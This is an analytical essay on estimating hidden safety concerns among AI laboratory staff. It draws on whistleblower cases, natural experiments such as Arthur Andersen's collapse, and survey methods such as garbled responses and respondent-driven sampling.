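This works even if some employees lie to hurt honest managers. It also works if complaints rise by 18 points, because a reformed manager may stop threatening a hostile employee, who then falsely complains about him.

The calculation fails if the board changes the two rates by different factors. In a hypothetical example from Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the board investigates more often and gives employees more deniability. Average complaints fall from 70% to 30%, while misconduct rises from zero to 30%. A similar fall in complaints after a laboratory reformed its hotline would not show that its managers were behaving better.

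A newspaper reader cannot use this method because they cannot set investigation rates, but a board or a regulator that oversees many teams could try it. The bound depends on managers and employees having had time to adjust to each policy. The paper recommends first giving employees enough deniability that they complain, then raising both rates in proportion until complaints fall.

### What speaking costs at AI laboratories

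OpenAI used to press departing employees to sign non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have indefinitely barred them from criticizing the company, even based on public facts, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them.

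The number of people this freed is disputed. The forum post that AIWI cites for the 500 or more people bound by the terms lists only 5 whose release has been publicly confirmed. That count is weak evidence of how many people OpenAI released, because publicly confirming a release is itself a form of speaking. The count would be five if OpenAI had released all 500 and 1% of them had announced it, or if it had released only those five.

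Former employees must also believe the promise. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that an agreement can deter people even when a court might refuse to enforce it. The main California statute protects employees who report violations of law to the government or inside the company, but not those who warn about a dangerous release that is legal. A federal law gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets only when the disclosure is made confidentially to an official or a lawyer and concerns a suspected violation.

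OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang gave employees new evidence about the risks of speaking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1, 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company opened a leak investigation after The Information published details of a technique in OpenAI's Astra model. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt denies that he leaked confidential information to The Information.

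All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. The proposal asked companies not to build models whose written reasoning humans could no longer read. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He said the company told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

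Wang's case is different. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI denies retaliation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. It added that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company also told NPR the three had broken policies more than once, and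 that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. Continued vagueness is only weak evidence that OpenAI has no case, because it may have other reasons to withhold details. They might reveal the model designs it was trying to protect or give the three material for a lawsuit, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. The vagueness would be strong evidence if OpenAI could prove its case without these risks.

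The dismissals can silence other employees whichever account is true. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His report is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable if staff don't know what the three did wrong. Suppose that, in this section's first example, fear halves the chance of hearing a public critic, from 30% to 15% at a careless laboratory and from 5% to 2.5% at a careful one. The likelihood ratio for silence then falls from 1.4 to 1.15. A few quiet months at OpenAI after the dismissals should therefore reassure outsiders even less than a similar period before them.

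### Heckman's two equations

James Heckman's selection model uses differences in the cost of speaking to estimate what silent people think. One equation describes opinion, and the other describes who speaks:

opinion = a + b × x + u

a person speaks if c + d × x + e × z + v > 0

Here x is a factor that may affect both opinion and speaking, such as whether a person worked on safety, while z affects speaking but has no direct effect on opinion. The terms u and v stand for everything else that influences opinion and speaking. The researcher estimates the numbers a to e.

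Self-selection enters through the correlation between u and v, written ρ. If ρ is zero, speakers are representative of people with the same x. If it is positive, people with unusually harsh opinions are also unusually likely to speak. Heckman's standard version assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable form of the bell curve, and gives v a standard deviation of 1. Then

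average opinion of speakers = a + b × x + ρ × σ × M

where σ is the standard deviation of u. M is the height of the standard bell curve at k = c + d × x + e × z, divided by the area to the left of k, which is the speaking rate. It is 0.80 when half of a group speaks, 1.75 when 10% does and 2.67 when 1% does. When speaking is rarer, the speakers are more extreme.

Suppose that 600 former employees signed a non-disparagement agreement and 6 of them speak, while 60 similar people did not sign and 6 of them speak. The speakers who signed average 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the harshest criticism, and the speakers who did not sign average 6.8. The speaking rates are 1% and 10%, so M differs by about 0.91 between the groups. Dividing the 0.9-point gap by 0.91 gives about 0.99 for ρ × σ. M is 2.67 for those who signed, so their correction is 0.99 × 2.67, or 2.6 points, which leaves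 an average of about 5.1 for everyone who signed, including those who stayed silent. The same calculation gives 5.1 for those who did not sign.

The calculation needs the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that signing the agreement changed who spoke but not what was true or what people believed. If the company introduced the agreement during its most careless year, those who signed might be harsher because they saw worse things. Anyone using the model would then mistake a difference in culture for one in selection. Without any z, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve, which nobody can check among people who stay silent.

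Twelve speakers are also far too few. With only one x and one z, the model has seven unknowns: the five letters, ρ and σ. Even in the simpler example, if opinions within each group of speakers have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error around 5.1 is about 5.6 points in either direction, a range wider than the whole scale.

The reasoning behind the model is still useful with a dozen speakers. When speaking becomes easier, some people speak who would otherwise have stayed quiet. If these new speakers are much milder than the earlier critics, the people who remain silent are probably milder still, but if they are just as harsh, the earlier critics were less exceptional than they seemed. The outsider therefore needs an event that made speaking easier or harder, or changed the chance of discovery, without changing the culture.

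### Fraud after Arthur Andersen's collapse

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after the 2001 scandal at its client Enron, an energy company, was such an event. Roughly a fifth of large public companies in the US had used Andersen, and all of them had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also examined these companies more closely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

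They looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when the intense scrutiny started. The scrutiny could not have prevented those frauds, because nobody had expected it. The study also assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. To check this, Dyck and colleagues compared 483 Andersen clients with 1,792 other large companies in 1998–2000 on eight measures, and found no sign of excess fraud. A further assumption is that the scrutiny uncovered every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Under these assumptions,

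share of fraud normally detected = detection rate at other companies / detection rate at former Andersen clients

If investigators found old frauds at 3% of other companies and 9% of former Andersen clients, they would normally be catching a third of frauds. The study's actual best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate is 29% for fraud that auditors exposed and 52% for cases that led to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

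The true detection rate would be lower than 33% if some frauds at former Andersen clients escaped even the extra scrutiny, or if the Enron scandal had made everyone look harder at other companies too. The hidden share of fraud is therefore at least as large as the estimate.

Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (range 7% to 14%). These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled the cases before a court could rule on intent. A clean record proves little, because if 10% of companies commit fraud and a third of them get caught, about 6.9% of the companies with no detected fraud are committing it.

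Nobody has a similar detection rate for safety problems at AI laboratories, and a laboratory's habits are harder to document than a false financial statement. Still, an outsider could copy the design if an unexpected event forced some laboratories, but not other similar ones, to open their records.

### Employer reviews after limits on secrecy

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies a change much closer to the situation of laboratory employees. Beginning in 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. The paper uses millions of Glassdoor reviews to examine how the laws affected what workers wrote, particularly in industries where such agreements are common.

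The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) found that average ratings fell by about 6%, which would be about a fifth of a star for an employer with 3.5 stars. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". Workers also became less likely to hide details of their identity. An earlier version, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), found that ratings fell by about 5% and that work-related complaints to federal agencies increased.

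The most natural explanation for the lower ratings is that workers had been holding back criticism. A sudden decline in working conditions could also lower ratings, but it would have to happen in these states when the laws changed, and mainly in industries that relied on secrecy. If the laws pushed employers to behave better, ratings would tend to rise, which would hide part of the effect of franker reviews. Ratings fell mostly at employers that already had low ones, so the earlier silence had made bad employers look more like good ones.

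The comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of the agreements, because the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues note. This is a serious problem for a legislator deciding which change to copy, but a minor one for someone asking whether fear had suppressed criticism, since both changes made speaking less dangerous.

The press seems to respond similarly. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements that covered misconduct, news about affected companies increased and became more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. If this carries over to AI, a famous laboratory with thousands of staff may have more suppressed news than an obscure one.

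### What OpenAI's 2024 release could reveal

OpenAI's release of former employees from its non-disparagement terms looks like a natural experiment of the same kind. It made speaking less risky for people who had already left, without changing what they had seen. An outsider could follow Dyck and colleagues and count only accounts of events before May 2024, so that later changes in OpenAI's culture could not explain a rise in those accounts.

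A comparison with former employees who never signed would help to separate the effect of the release from that of the publicity around it. Suppose that 500 people had signed, and 2 of them spoke in the year before the release and 12 in the year after. Of 100 people who had not signed, 3 spoke before and 6 after. If publicity affected both groups equally, it would account for a doubling in each, and the release would account for the remaining factor of three in the sixfold rise among those who signed. But people who refused to sign are unusual, and someone like Daniel Kokotajlo might respond to publicity quite differently from a colleague who signed.

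Other events in the same weeks make the real comparison much less reliable. OpenAI had fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov that April for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, and the firings could have frightened others into silence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May, and the company closed the team they had led on controlling highly capable AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by people known for their concern about safety. Because so many critics had just left, former employees as a group would probably have become more critical that spring even if OpenAI had kept its terms.

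The accounts of people who spoke only after the release would therefore be more informative than their number. Mild accounts would suggest that the terms had mostly suppressed minor complaints. Detailed accounts of serious incidents would suggest that the earlier silence had hidden a lot. If few people spoke, their low number would be hard to interpret, since many of those who stayed silent would still own OpenAI shares, owe the company confidentiality or doubt its promise.

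### What SB 53 could reveal

SB 53 is the first US state law to include whistleblower protections for AI employees, according to AIWI. The draft that LawAI analyzed protected people who reasonably believed they were disclosing a "critical risk". It defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion in damage, through one of four routes, such as a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The draft also covered disclosures about a company's false or misleading statements on how it managed such risks.

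Because the protection is narrow, reports it covers can be compared with complaints it doesn't. If the law encouraged people to speak, reports about catastrophic risks should rise more than complaints about, say, advertising in ChatGPT, whereas a general decline in morale would probably increase both. This is similar to comparing "Pros" with "Cons" on Glassdoor, where the only information that increased was the kind the laws had made safer to share.

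However, the reports may never become public. Whistleblower laws of this kind typically protect disclosures to officials or managers, not to newspapers. An employee who would once have called a reporter might now write to a regulator, so a successful law could reduce public criticism. To learn anything from SB 53, an outsider would need counts of confidential reports, preferably with the dates of both the event and the report.

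SB 53 also applies to every laboratory in California, so none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison group. Comparing OpenAI's California staff with its British staff would hold the company constant, but the two offices may do different work, and British employees have their own legal protections. Other events in 2026 could also have changed the number of reports without SB 53. The Hugging Face attack gave employees more to report, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to people who spoke, and Anthropic's stock-market listing meant its staff had more to lose.

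The October dismissals are a poor natural experiment for a different reason. They probably made speaking out at OpenAI riskier, but the two sides' dispute is partly about whether the culture stayed the same. If OpenAI fired three people only for mishandling secrets, its treatment of safety concerns may not have changed, and a later fall in criticism would mostly reflect fear or confusion about the rules. If it fired them for raising safety concerns, the dismissals are themselves an example of the culture the outsider is trying to measure.

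## Reaching current and silent staff

The most direct way to learn what silent employees think is to survey them. Ideally, an independent surveyor would draw names at random from a complete staff list. Everyone selected would answer truthfully because nobody at the company could trace an answer to a person, and the surveyor would publish the response rate with the results.

Each departure from this ideal reintroduces selection bias. A list of current staff leaves out people who quit over the problem. If managers choose who takes part, they can pass over known critics. An open link tends to attract people with strong feelings. When the personnel department runs the survey, employees who distrust the company may ignore it or give a safe answer. A reader who sees 300 answers but no response rate can't tell whether the surveyor invited 320 people or 5,000.

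A survey with a good response rate can still misstate the share of critics. Suppose a survey goes to all 1,000 employees of a laboratory, 200 of whom are critics, and 50% of the critics and 70% of the others answer. The response rate is 66%, but critics make up only 15% of the 660 respondents, compared with 20% of staff. The odds rule for speakers also applies here, with response rates in place of speaking rates. The distortion is usually much smaller than in the press, because the response rates of critics and others seldom differ by a factor of ten. If critics were twice as likely as others to answer, they would be 33% of respondents, compared with 71% of the public speakers in the earlier example.

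### The people who don't answer

Employees who refuse surveys tend to be unhappier than those who answer them. In *Employee attitude surveys*, Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues compared 194 employees of various organizations by whether they would fill in an employee survey if asked. Those who would refuse were more likely to intend to quit, less committed to their organization and less satisfied with their supervisors and jobs. They also thought worse of how their employer handles survey data. All 194 had agreed to take part in the study, so it probably missed the most determined refusers.

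*Profiling active and passive nonrespondents to an organizational survey* (Rogelberg, Conway and colleagues, 2003), a field study of 405 people, separated active nonrespondents, who choose not to take part, from passive ones, who forget or never get round to it. Most nonrespondents were passive, and the passive group's attitudes were similar to those of people who had answered. The active nonrespondents were less satisfied with the organization behind the survey.

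The mix of passive and active nonrespondents can matter more than the response rate. In the earlier survey, 600 of 1,000 employees answered, and 40% of those were critical. Suppose that 40% of passive nonrespondents are also critical, and 80% of active ones. If 60 of the 400 nonrespondents refused on purpose, about 42% of the whole staff are critical, and the published 40% is nearly right. If 300 refused on purpose, the true figure is 52%. Active refusal could be unusually common at a laboratory that has just dismissed people over their contacts with outsiders.

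Researchers often try to learn about nonrespondents from people who answered late, on the theory that someone who needed three reminders resembles someone who ignored them all. Borg and Tuten (2003), in *Early versus Later Respondents in Intranet-based, Organizational Surveys*, used exact return times from two online employee surveys and found no relationship between return time and job satisfaction. This suggests that passive nonrespondents, who meant to answer but forgot, are probably about as satisfied as respondents, since they have much in common with people who answer late. It is much weaker evidence about active refusers, who wouldn't have answered even with more reminders.

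A better check is to pick a random sample of the people who didn't answer and approach them another way, for example by telephone after an online survey. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* describes this method, and its title suggests another, which is to add a button marked "I do not wish to take part" so that the surveyor can count at least some of the active refusers. *Employee Surveys Administered Online*, a study of military and civilian workers, found that problems with the online format itself had discouraged some from completing a survey about their workplace.

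Readers can't assume that anyone has done such checks. *The Reporting of Nonresponse Analyses in Survey Research (2007)* found that fewer than a third of survey studies included an analysis of nonresponse.

### A precedent from oil refining

In March 2005 an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel on its safety culture. According to the board, the 11-member panel was led by former Secretary of State James Baker and covered all five of BP's US refineries.

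The panel examined process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks in chemical processing rather than everyday injuries such as falls. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) describes how the panel combined a staff survey with refinery visits, interviews and a review of company documents. Panel members interviewed more than 700 employees, from hourly refinery workers to the chief executive, according to The Independent.

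The main contrast was between executives and hourly workers. The panel concluded that executives had apparently believed they were handling process safety properly, while many hourly workers gave a different picture when interviewed about incidents and near misses. An outsider who interviewed only the executives might have heard sincere, well-informed people describe a company in good order, so a survey of a laboratory should report its results separately for managers and for the staff who do the work.

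Although BP paid for the panel, a federal agency had asked for the inquiry after a disaster, and the panel published a critical report. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt called the work thorough and independent, though her own agency had proposed it. Company funding therefore seems less of a threat to a survey than company control over the questions, the sample or the publication.

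The panel's questionnaire is public, so other companies could have used it. Two years after the report, Rodriguez et al. surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, who said that few organizations had used it. Those respondents were volunteers too, and presumably more interested in process safety than most people in their industry.

### How a garbled survey works

A random sample and a high response rate are no use if frightened employees answer "no" when they mean "yes". A garbled survey protects them by adding false "yes" answers to the records. It works as follows:

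1. The surveyor chooses a garbling rate, such as 20%, and announces it to the staff.
2. Each employee answers a sensitive question, such as "Has your manager told you to drop a safety concern?"
3. Before storing anything, the software changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20%. It leaves every real "yes" alone.
4. The analyst, who sees only the altered records, corrects the total.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employees answer "yes" and 800 answer "no". The software changes about 160 of the 800, so 360 records, or 36%, say "yes". If p is the true share, r the recorded share and g the garbling rate, then r = p + g(1 − p), which rearranges to

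p = (r − g) / (1 − g)

Here the true share is (0.36 − 0.20)/0.80, or 20%, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing which employees really answered "yes". A manager who stole the records would find 360 apparent complaints, of which 160 came from the software.

More garbling protects employees better but makes the results less precise. The table assumes that the true answer is "yes" for 20% of employees. The likelihood ratio in the second column is the factor by which a recorded "yes" should multiply a manager's odds that a particular employee complained.

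| Garbling rate | Likelihood ratio of a recorded "yes" | Recorded "yes" answers that are real | Respondents needed, compared with no garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 71% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 2.25 times as many |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 6 times as many |

Even at 20%, the protection has limits. A manager who already puts the chance that an employee complained at 50% would raise that estimate to 83% after seeing a "yes" beside the employee's name. Garbling protects people best when the manager had no particular reason to suspect them.

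An older method, proposed by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, leaves the randomizing to the respondent. In one version, the respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. A worried employee who rolls a 1 can break the rule and say "no". As more people do this, each remaining "yes" becomes more incriminating, which gives others a reason to do the same. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) calls this method "soft garbling" and uses "hard garbling" for the kind in which software does the randomizing and nobody can opt out.

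They also describe how fixing the number of automatic "yes" answers in advance recovers some precision. If the software sets exactly 100 of 500 randomly sampled employees to "yes" and 180 records show "yes", then 80 of the other 400, or 20%, must have answered "yes" themselves. The margin of error falls from about 5.3 points to 3.9. The drawback is that leaked records can reveal a complaint. In a team of seven with exactly one automatic "yes", a second "yes" proves that somebody complained.

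### What garment workers reported under protection

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers, whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. Interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers at two of its plants by phone, a response rate of 63%. The nonresponse was mostly passive, since nearly all of it came from interviewers failing to reach workers.

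The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some answered directly, and others knew the software would garble their answers. In some versions the interviewers also chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, or didn't ask workers to name their team and supervisor.

| Conduct by a direct supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Estimated share from garbled answers |
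|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behavior | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% |

(The last column is estimated separately from all the garbled versions together, so it doesn't exactly equal the second column plus the increase.) Workers were assigned versions at random, so the groups should have had much the same experiences. The increases therefore measure silence among people who had already agreed to take part. Nearly three-quarters of the workers who would report physical or sexual harassment under protection kept quiet when asked directly, as did about 31% of those who would report threatening behavior. Friendly conversation and leaving out team names had only weak effects.

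An employer who had asked directly would have concluded that physical harassment was rare and probably committed by a few bad supervisors. The garbled answers implied that a quarter of the production teams in the sample had at least one victim of physical harassment, and 40% had at least one victim of sexual harassment. A team with one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having a second, so a company that waits for two complaints before acting would miss most cases.

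Even with garbled answers, a survey measures what people choose to report. Deniable records make it safer for a worker with a grudge to accuse an innocent supervisor, so some of the additional reports could be false. The size of the effect may also differ considerably among well-paid engineers asked about skipped safety tests. Still, if a laboratory asks its staff directly whether managers suppress safety concerns and 2% say yes, that is weak evidence that suppression is rare, even with a response rate of 95%.

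### Finding employees without a staff list

The Bangladeshi manufacturer cooperated with the researchers. If a laboratory refuses to help, an outsider has no staff list and may have to find employees through other employees.

The standard method is respondent-driven sampling. The surveyor starts with a few people, called seeds, who each recruit a few colleagues, who recruit others in turn. People with more contacts are more likely to be recruited, so the usual estimate weights each person by one divided by their number of contacts. Suppose 60 respondents, 30 of them critical, know 20 colleagues each, and another 40 respondents, 10 of them critical, know 5 colleagues each. The raw share of critics is 40%. The weighted share is (30/20 + 10/5) / (60/20 + 40/5), or 32%.

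This correction assumes that people recruit at random from among their contacts, but they tend to pick people who are like themselves or easy to persuade. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each respondent list as many eligible contacts as possible and that the researcher pick from the list at random.

The researchers simulated a network of 10,000 people, 70% of them women, and deliberately started the sample with ten young men. When respondents chose whom to recruit, they picked someone of the same sex and similar age nine times in ten, and the share of women in the sample was still well below 70% after 3,000 people had joined. Random recruitment got close to 70% much faster. But similar people still tend to know each other, so even with random recruitment, a survey that starts with a laboratory's critics might take many rounds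 to reach its enthusiasts.

Visokay and colleagues also ran both recruitment methods with Bangladeshi garment workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, when visiting factories and homes was unsafe. They asked workers for the phone numbers of colleagues in their recent call logs and paid 10 taka, about 12 US cents, for each. They compared the results for six traits, such as marriage and schooling, with a 2017 survey of 1,500 workers. The 95% intervals, calculated with the better of two methods, contained the 2017 figure for five of the six traits under random recruitment and four under ordinary recruitment.

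The difference is modest, and the 2017 figures may have been out of date. The results also cover only men, because the women's network was too sparse for the chains to spread. Seven in ten of the men who spoke to other garment workers by phone agreed to share phone numbers.

The researchers recommend their method for groups that are hard to reach for practical reasons, and warn against using it for stigmatized groups. Working at an AI laboratory is no secret, so a general staff survey might qualify. But after OpenAI's leak investigation, an employee there might well hesitate to send an outsider a list of colleagues. A list of those with safety concerns would be far more dangerous, and surveyors should not ask for one. Asking for the names of colleagues regardless of their opinions, and deleting the lists after use, would be safer.

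### When the response gives the source away

As in the earlier example of a board that investigates every complaint, an auditor's visit can expose the person whose confidential report prompted it.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, define protection against this kind of inference. They assume that the company knows how the auditor chooses targets and sees every audit. Under their guarantee, whatever method the company uses to guess from the audits whether someone filed a particular report, its chance of detecting a real report can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.1, a method that raises a false alarm 5% of the time can detect at most 15% of real reports. For someone who files three reports, the guarantee weakens to a δ of 0.3.

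By this standard, the board's best policy in that example protects employees rather weakly. The policy was to investigate 50% of complaints and about 5% of managers whom nobody had accused. Its δ was about 0.45, so a manager had a good idea of who had complained.

Richter and Kusner prove that trying to protect reporters by auditing a random team some of the time and the most-reported team the rest of the time is hardly better than ignoring the reports. With ten teams and a δ of 0.1, an auditor using this mixture can choose the most-reported team at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for one who picks entirely at random.

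They propose adding random noise to a running count of reports about each team and auditing the team with the highest noisy count. The noise needed grows only slowly with the number of audits. If one team attracts many more reports than any other, the noise rarely hides it. In simulations, the method did substantially better than the mixture.

Any design that makes a single report hard for the company to detect also limits how much that report can change what the auditor does. With a δ of 0.1, one report can raise the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points. A lone employee who knows about a catastrophic flaw might prefer less protection and a certain response. The guarantee is better suited to routine monitoring, where the auditor looks for teams that many people are worried about. A laboratory that acts on a staff survey faces a similar choice when only one answer from a small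 team is alarming.

### Surveys of AI staff so far

Surveys have reached people at frontier laboratories before, but they didn't measure safety culture. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) describes one sent to 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. It asked what laboratories should do, and the organizers had picked the experts. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported on a government-commissioned study that described significant safety concerns among laboratory workers. One author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", but the study's interviews don't show what proportion of a laboratory's staff were concerned.

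The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has developed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them and how companies respond. The university's ethics board approved the survey, and its core part takes five minutes. AIWI promises a report but does not appear to have published any results yet.

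The report may be useful when it is published, particularly as a catalog of the obstacles employees describe, but it won't show what share of any laboratory's staff face them. Recruitment is open, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or can calculate a meaningful response rate. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies. That gives loyal employees less reason to flood the survey with praise, but it also means the report won't offer a verdict on OpenAI or Anthropic.

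Open recruitment also makes it hard to tell real employees from impostors without learning who they are. AIWI plans to use controlled entry points for some recruits, trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and checks for contradictory answers. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although the same page promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee who reads both could reasonably decide not to take the survey.

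AIWI, which runs the survey, is not neutral either. It campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Employees who share its aims are more likely to trust it and respond than those who consider it hostile to their employer.

AIWI says that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign on whistleblowing policies, which had sought employees' support, and not over the Coventry survey. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The public can't read the letter and has only AIWI's description of it. If that description is accurate, at least one company was willing to use lawyers against an outsider who approached its staff, which would discourage other surveyors as well as respondents.

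In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, published a survey in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had stayed quiet about a concern. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

Her article was headlined "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety", but the question also covered capability and accuracy concerns. It asked whether people had, at any point in their careers, stayed quiet about such a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. An engineer who once let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy in a sales meeting would count, as would one who hid a serious danger. Most people who have attended meetings for ten years have probably kept an objection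 to themselves at some point, and a reader can't tell whether 82% is high without answers to the same question from bankers or nurses.

"AI workers" is also a broad category, which could include people who build customer-service tools at a bank. If, to use invented numbers, 10,000 of 500,000 AI workers were at frontier laboratories, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. If all 20 had stayed quiet instead of none, the overall figure would rise by only two percentage points. To say anything about OpenAI or Anthropic, Movchan would need to report how many of its respondents worked there and how it found them. A marketing agency also benefits from a number that newspapers will repeat, and asking a broad question is one way to get it.

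A poll by the publication Cybernews in the same month defined its sample more clearly. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, it questioned 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The researchers were not selected for working at laboratories, and the question was about policy rather than anyone's workplace.

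### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Companies can also bring in outside auditors. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for independent auditors to examine AI companies' safety standards. Standards are written policies, so checking them would not by itself reveal much about culture. An auditor who works inside a laboratory for months could learn much more about it.

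Records are probably the most useful thing such an evaluator could see. If a policy requires a test before every release, the evaluator can list the last 20 releases and check how many have a dated test result. This gives the share of those releases with a documented test, and no employee has to say anything. Records are weaker on matters that nobody writes down, such as a manager's sigh when somebody asks for another week, so the evaluator has to talk to staff about those.

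Who picks the staff then matters a great deal. Suppose 30 of 100 people who test models are critical. If the evaluator draws ten names at random, the chance of meeting no critics is about 2%, so ten contented testers would be strong evidence that critics are fewer than 30%. If the company picks the ten, the evaluator would expect to meet contented testers whether the laboratory is careful or careless. Even a random draw won't help if employees fear that their conversations will get back to managers, as some at OpenAI may after the October dismissals.

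Publication is another filter, since Apollo Research can publish findings based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI attests to them or there is independent proof. Suppose an assessor reaches four favorable and six unfavorable findings from such conversations and can't prove any of them independently. If the company attests to all four favorable findings but only two of the unfavorable ones, the published findings are four to two in its favor, although the full set was six to four against it. If the assessor reported every refusal, as Apollo is allowed to do, readers would at least learn that four findings were missing.

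Embedded evaluators also have jobs other than measuring culture. Apollo's is to test models, so it will learn about daily habits only as a by-product. An evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has some reason to be tactful. The Baker Panel, by contrast, existed to study safety culture. It interviewed people at every level and wrote one public report before disbanding.

### A minimum design for one laboratory

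A credible survey of a single laboratory would not need to be large, but it would need the company's agreement to several conditions before anyone saw an answer:

1. The company gives an outside surveyor its full payroll list, including contractors and everyone who left in the past year. The surveyor checks the total against an independent figure, such as the headcount in a prospectus.
2. The surveyor draws the sample at random, taking a larger share of the people who test models or handle incidents and weighting the results to compensate.
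3. Each person drawn gets a single-use code to enter on a personal device. The code proves employment, and the surveyor destroys the link between codes and names once the reminders are finished.
4. Most questions ask about experiences in a fixed period, such as "In the past six months, did you keep a safety concern to yourself because you feared the consequences?"
5. Software garbles the answers to sensitive questions at a published rate.
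6. The surveyor telephones a random sample of the people who didn't answer.
7. The surveyor publishes the questions, response rates and results by job type, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone. The company may comment but can't edit or veto.

Suppose a survey draws 1,000 of a laboratory's 5,000 employees, and 700 of them answer the question about keeping quiet. If the garbling rate is 20% and 40% of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share of "yes" answers among respondents is about 25%. The share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 17.5% to 47.5%, depending on how the other 300 would have answered.

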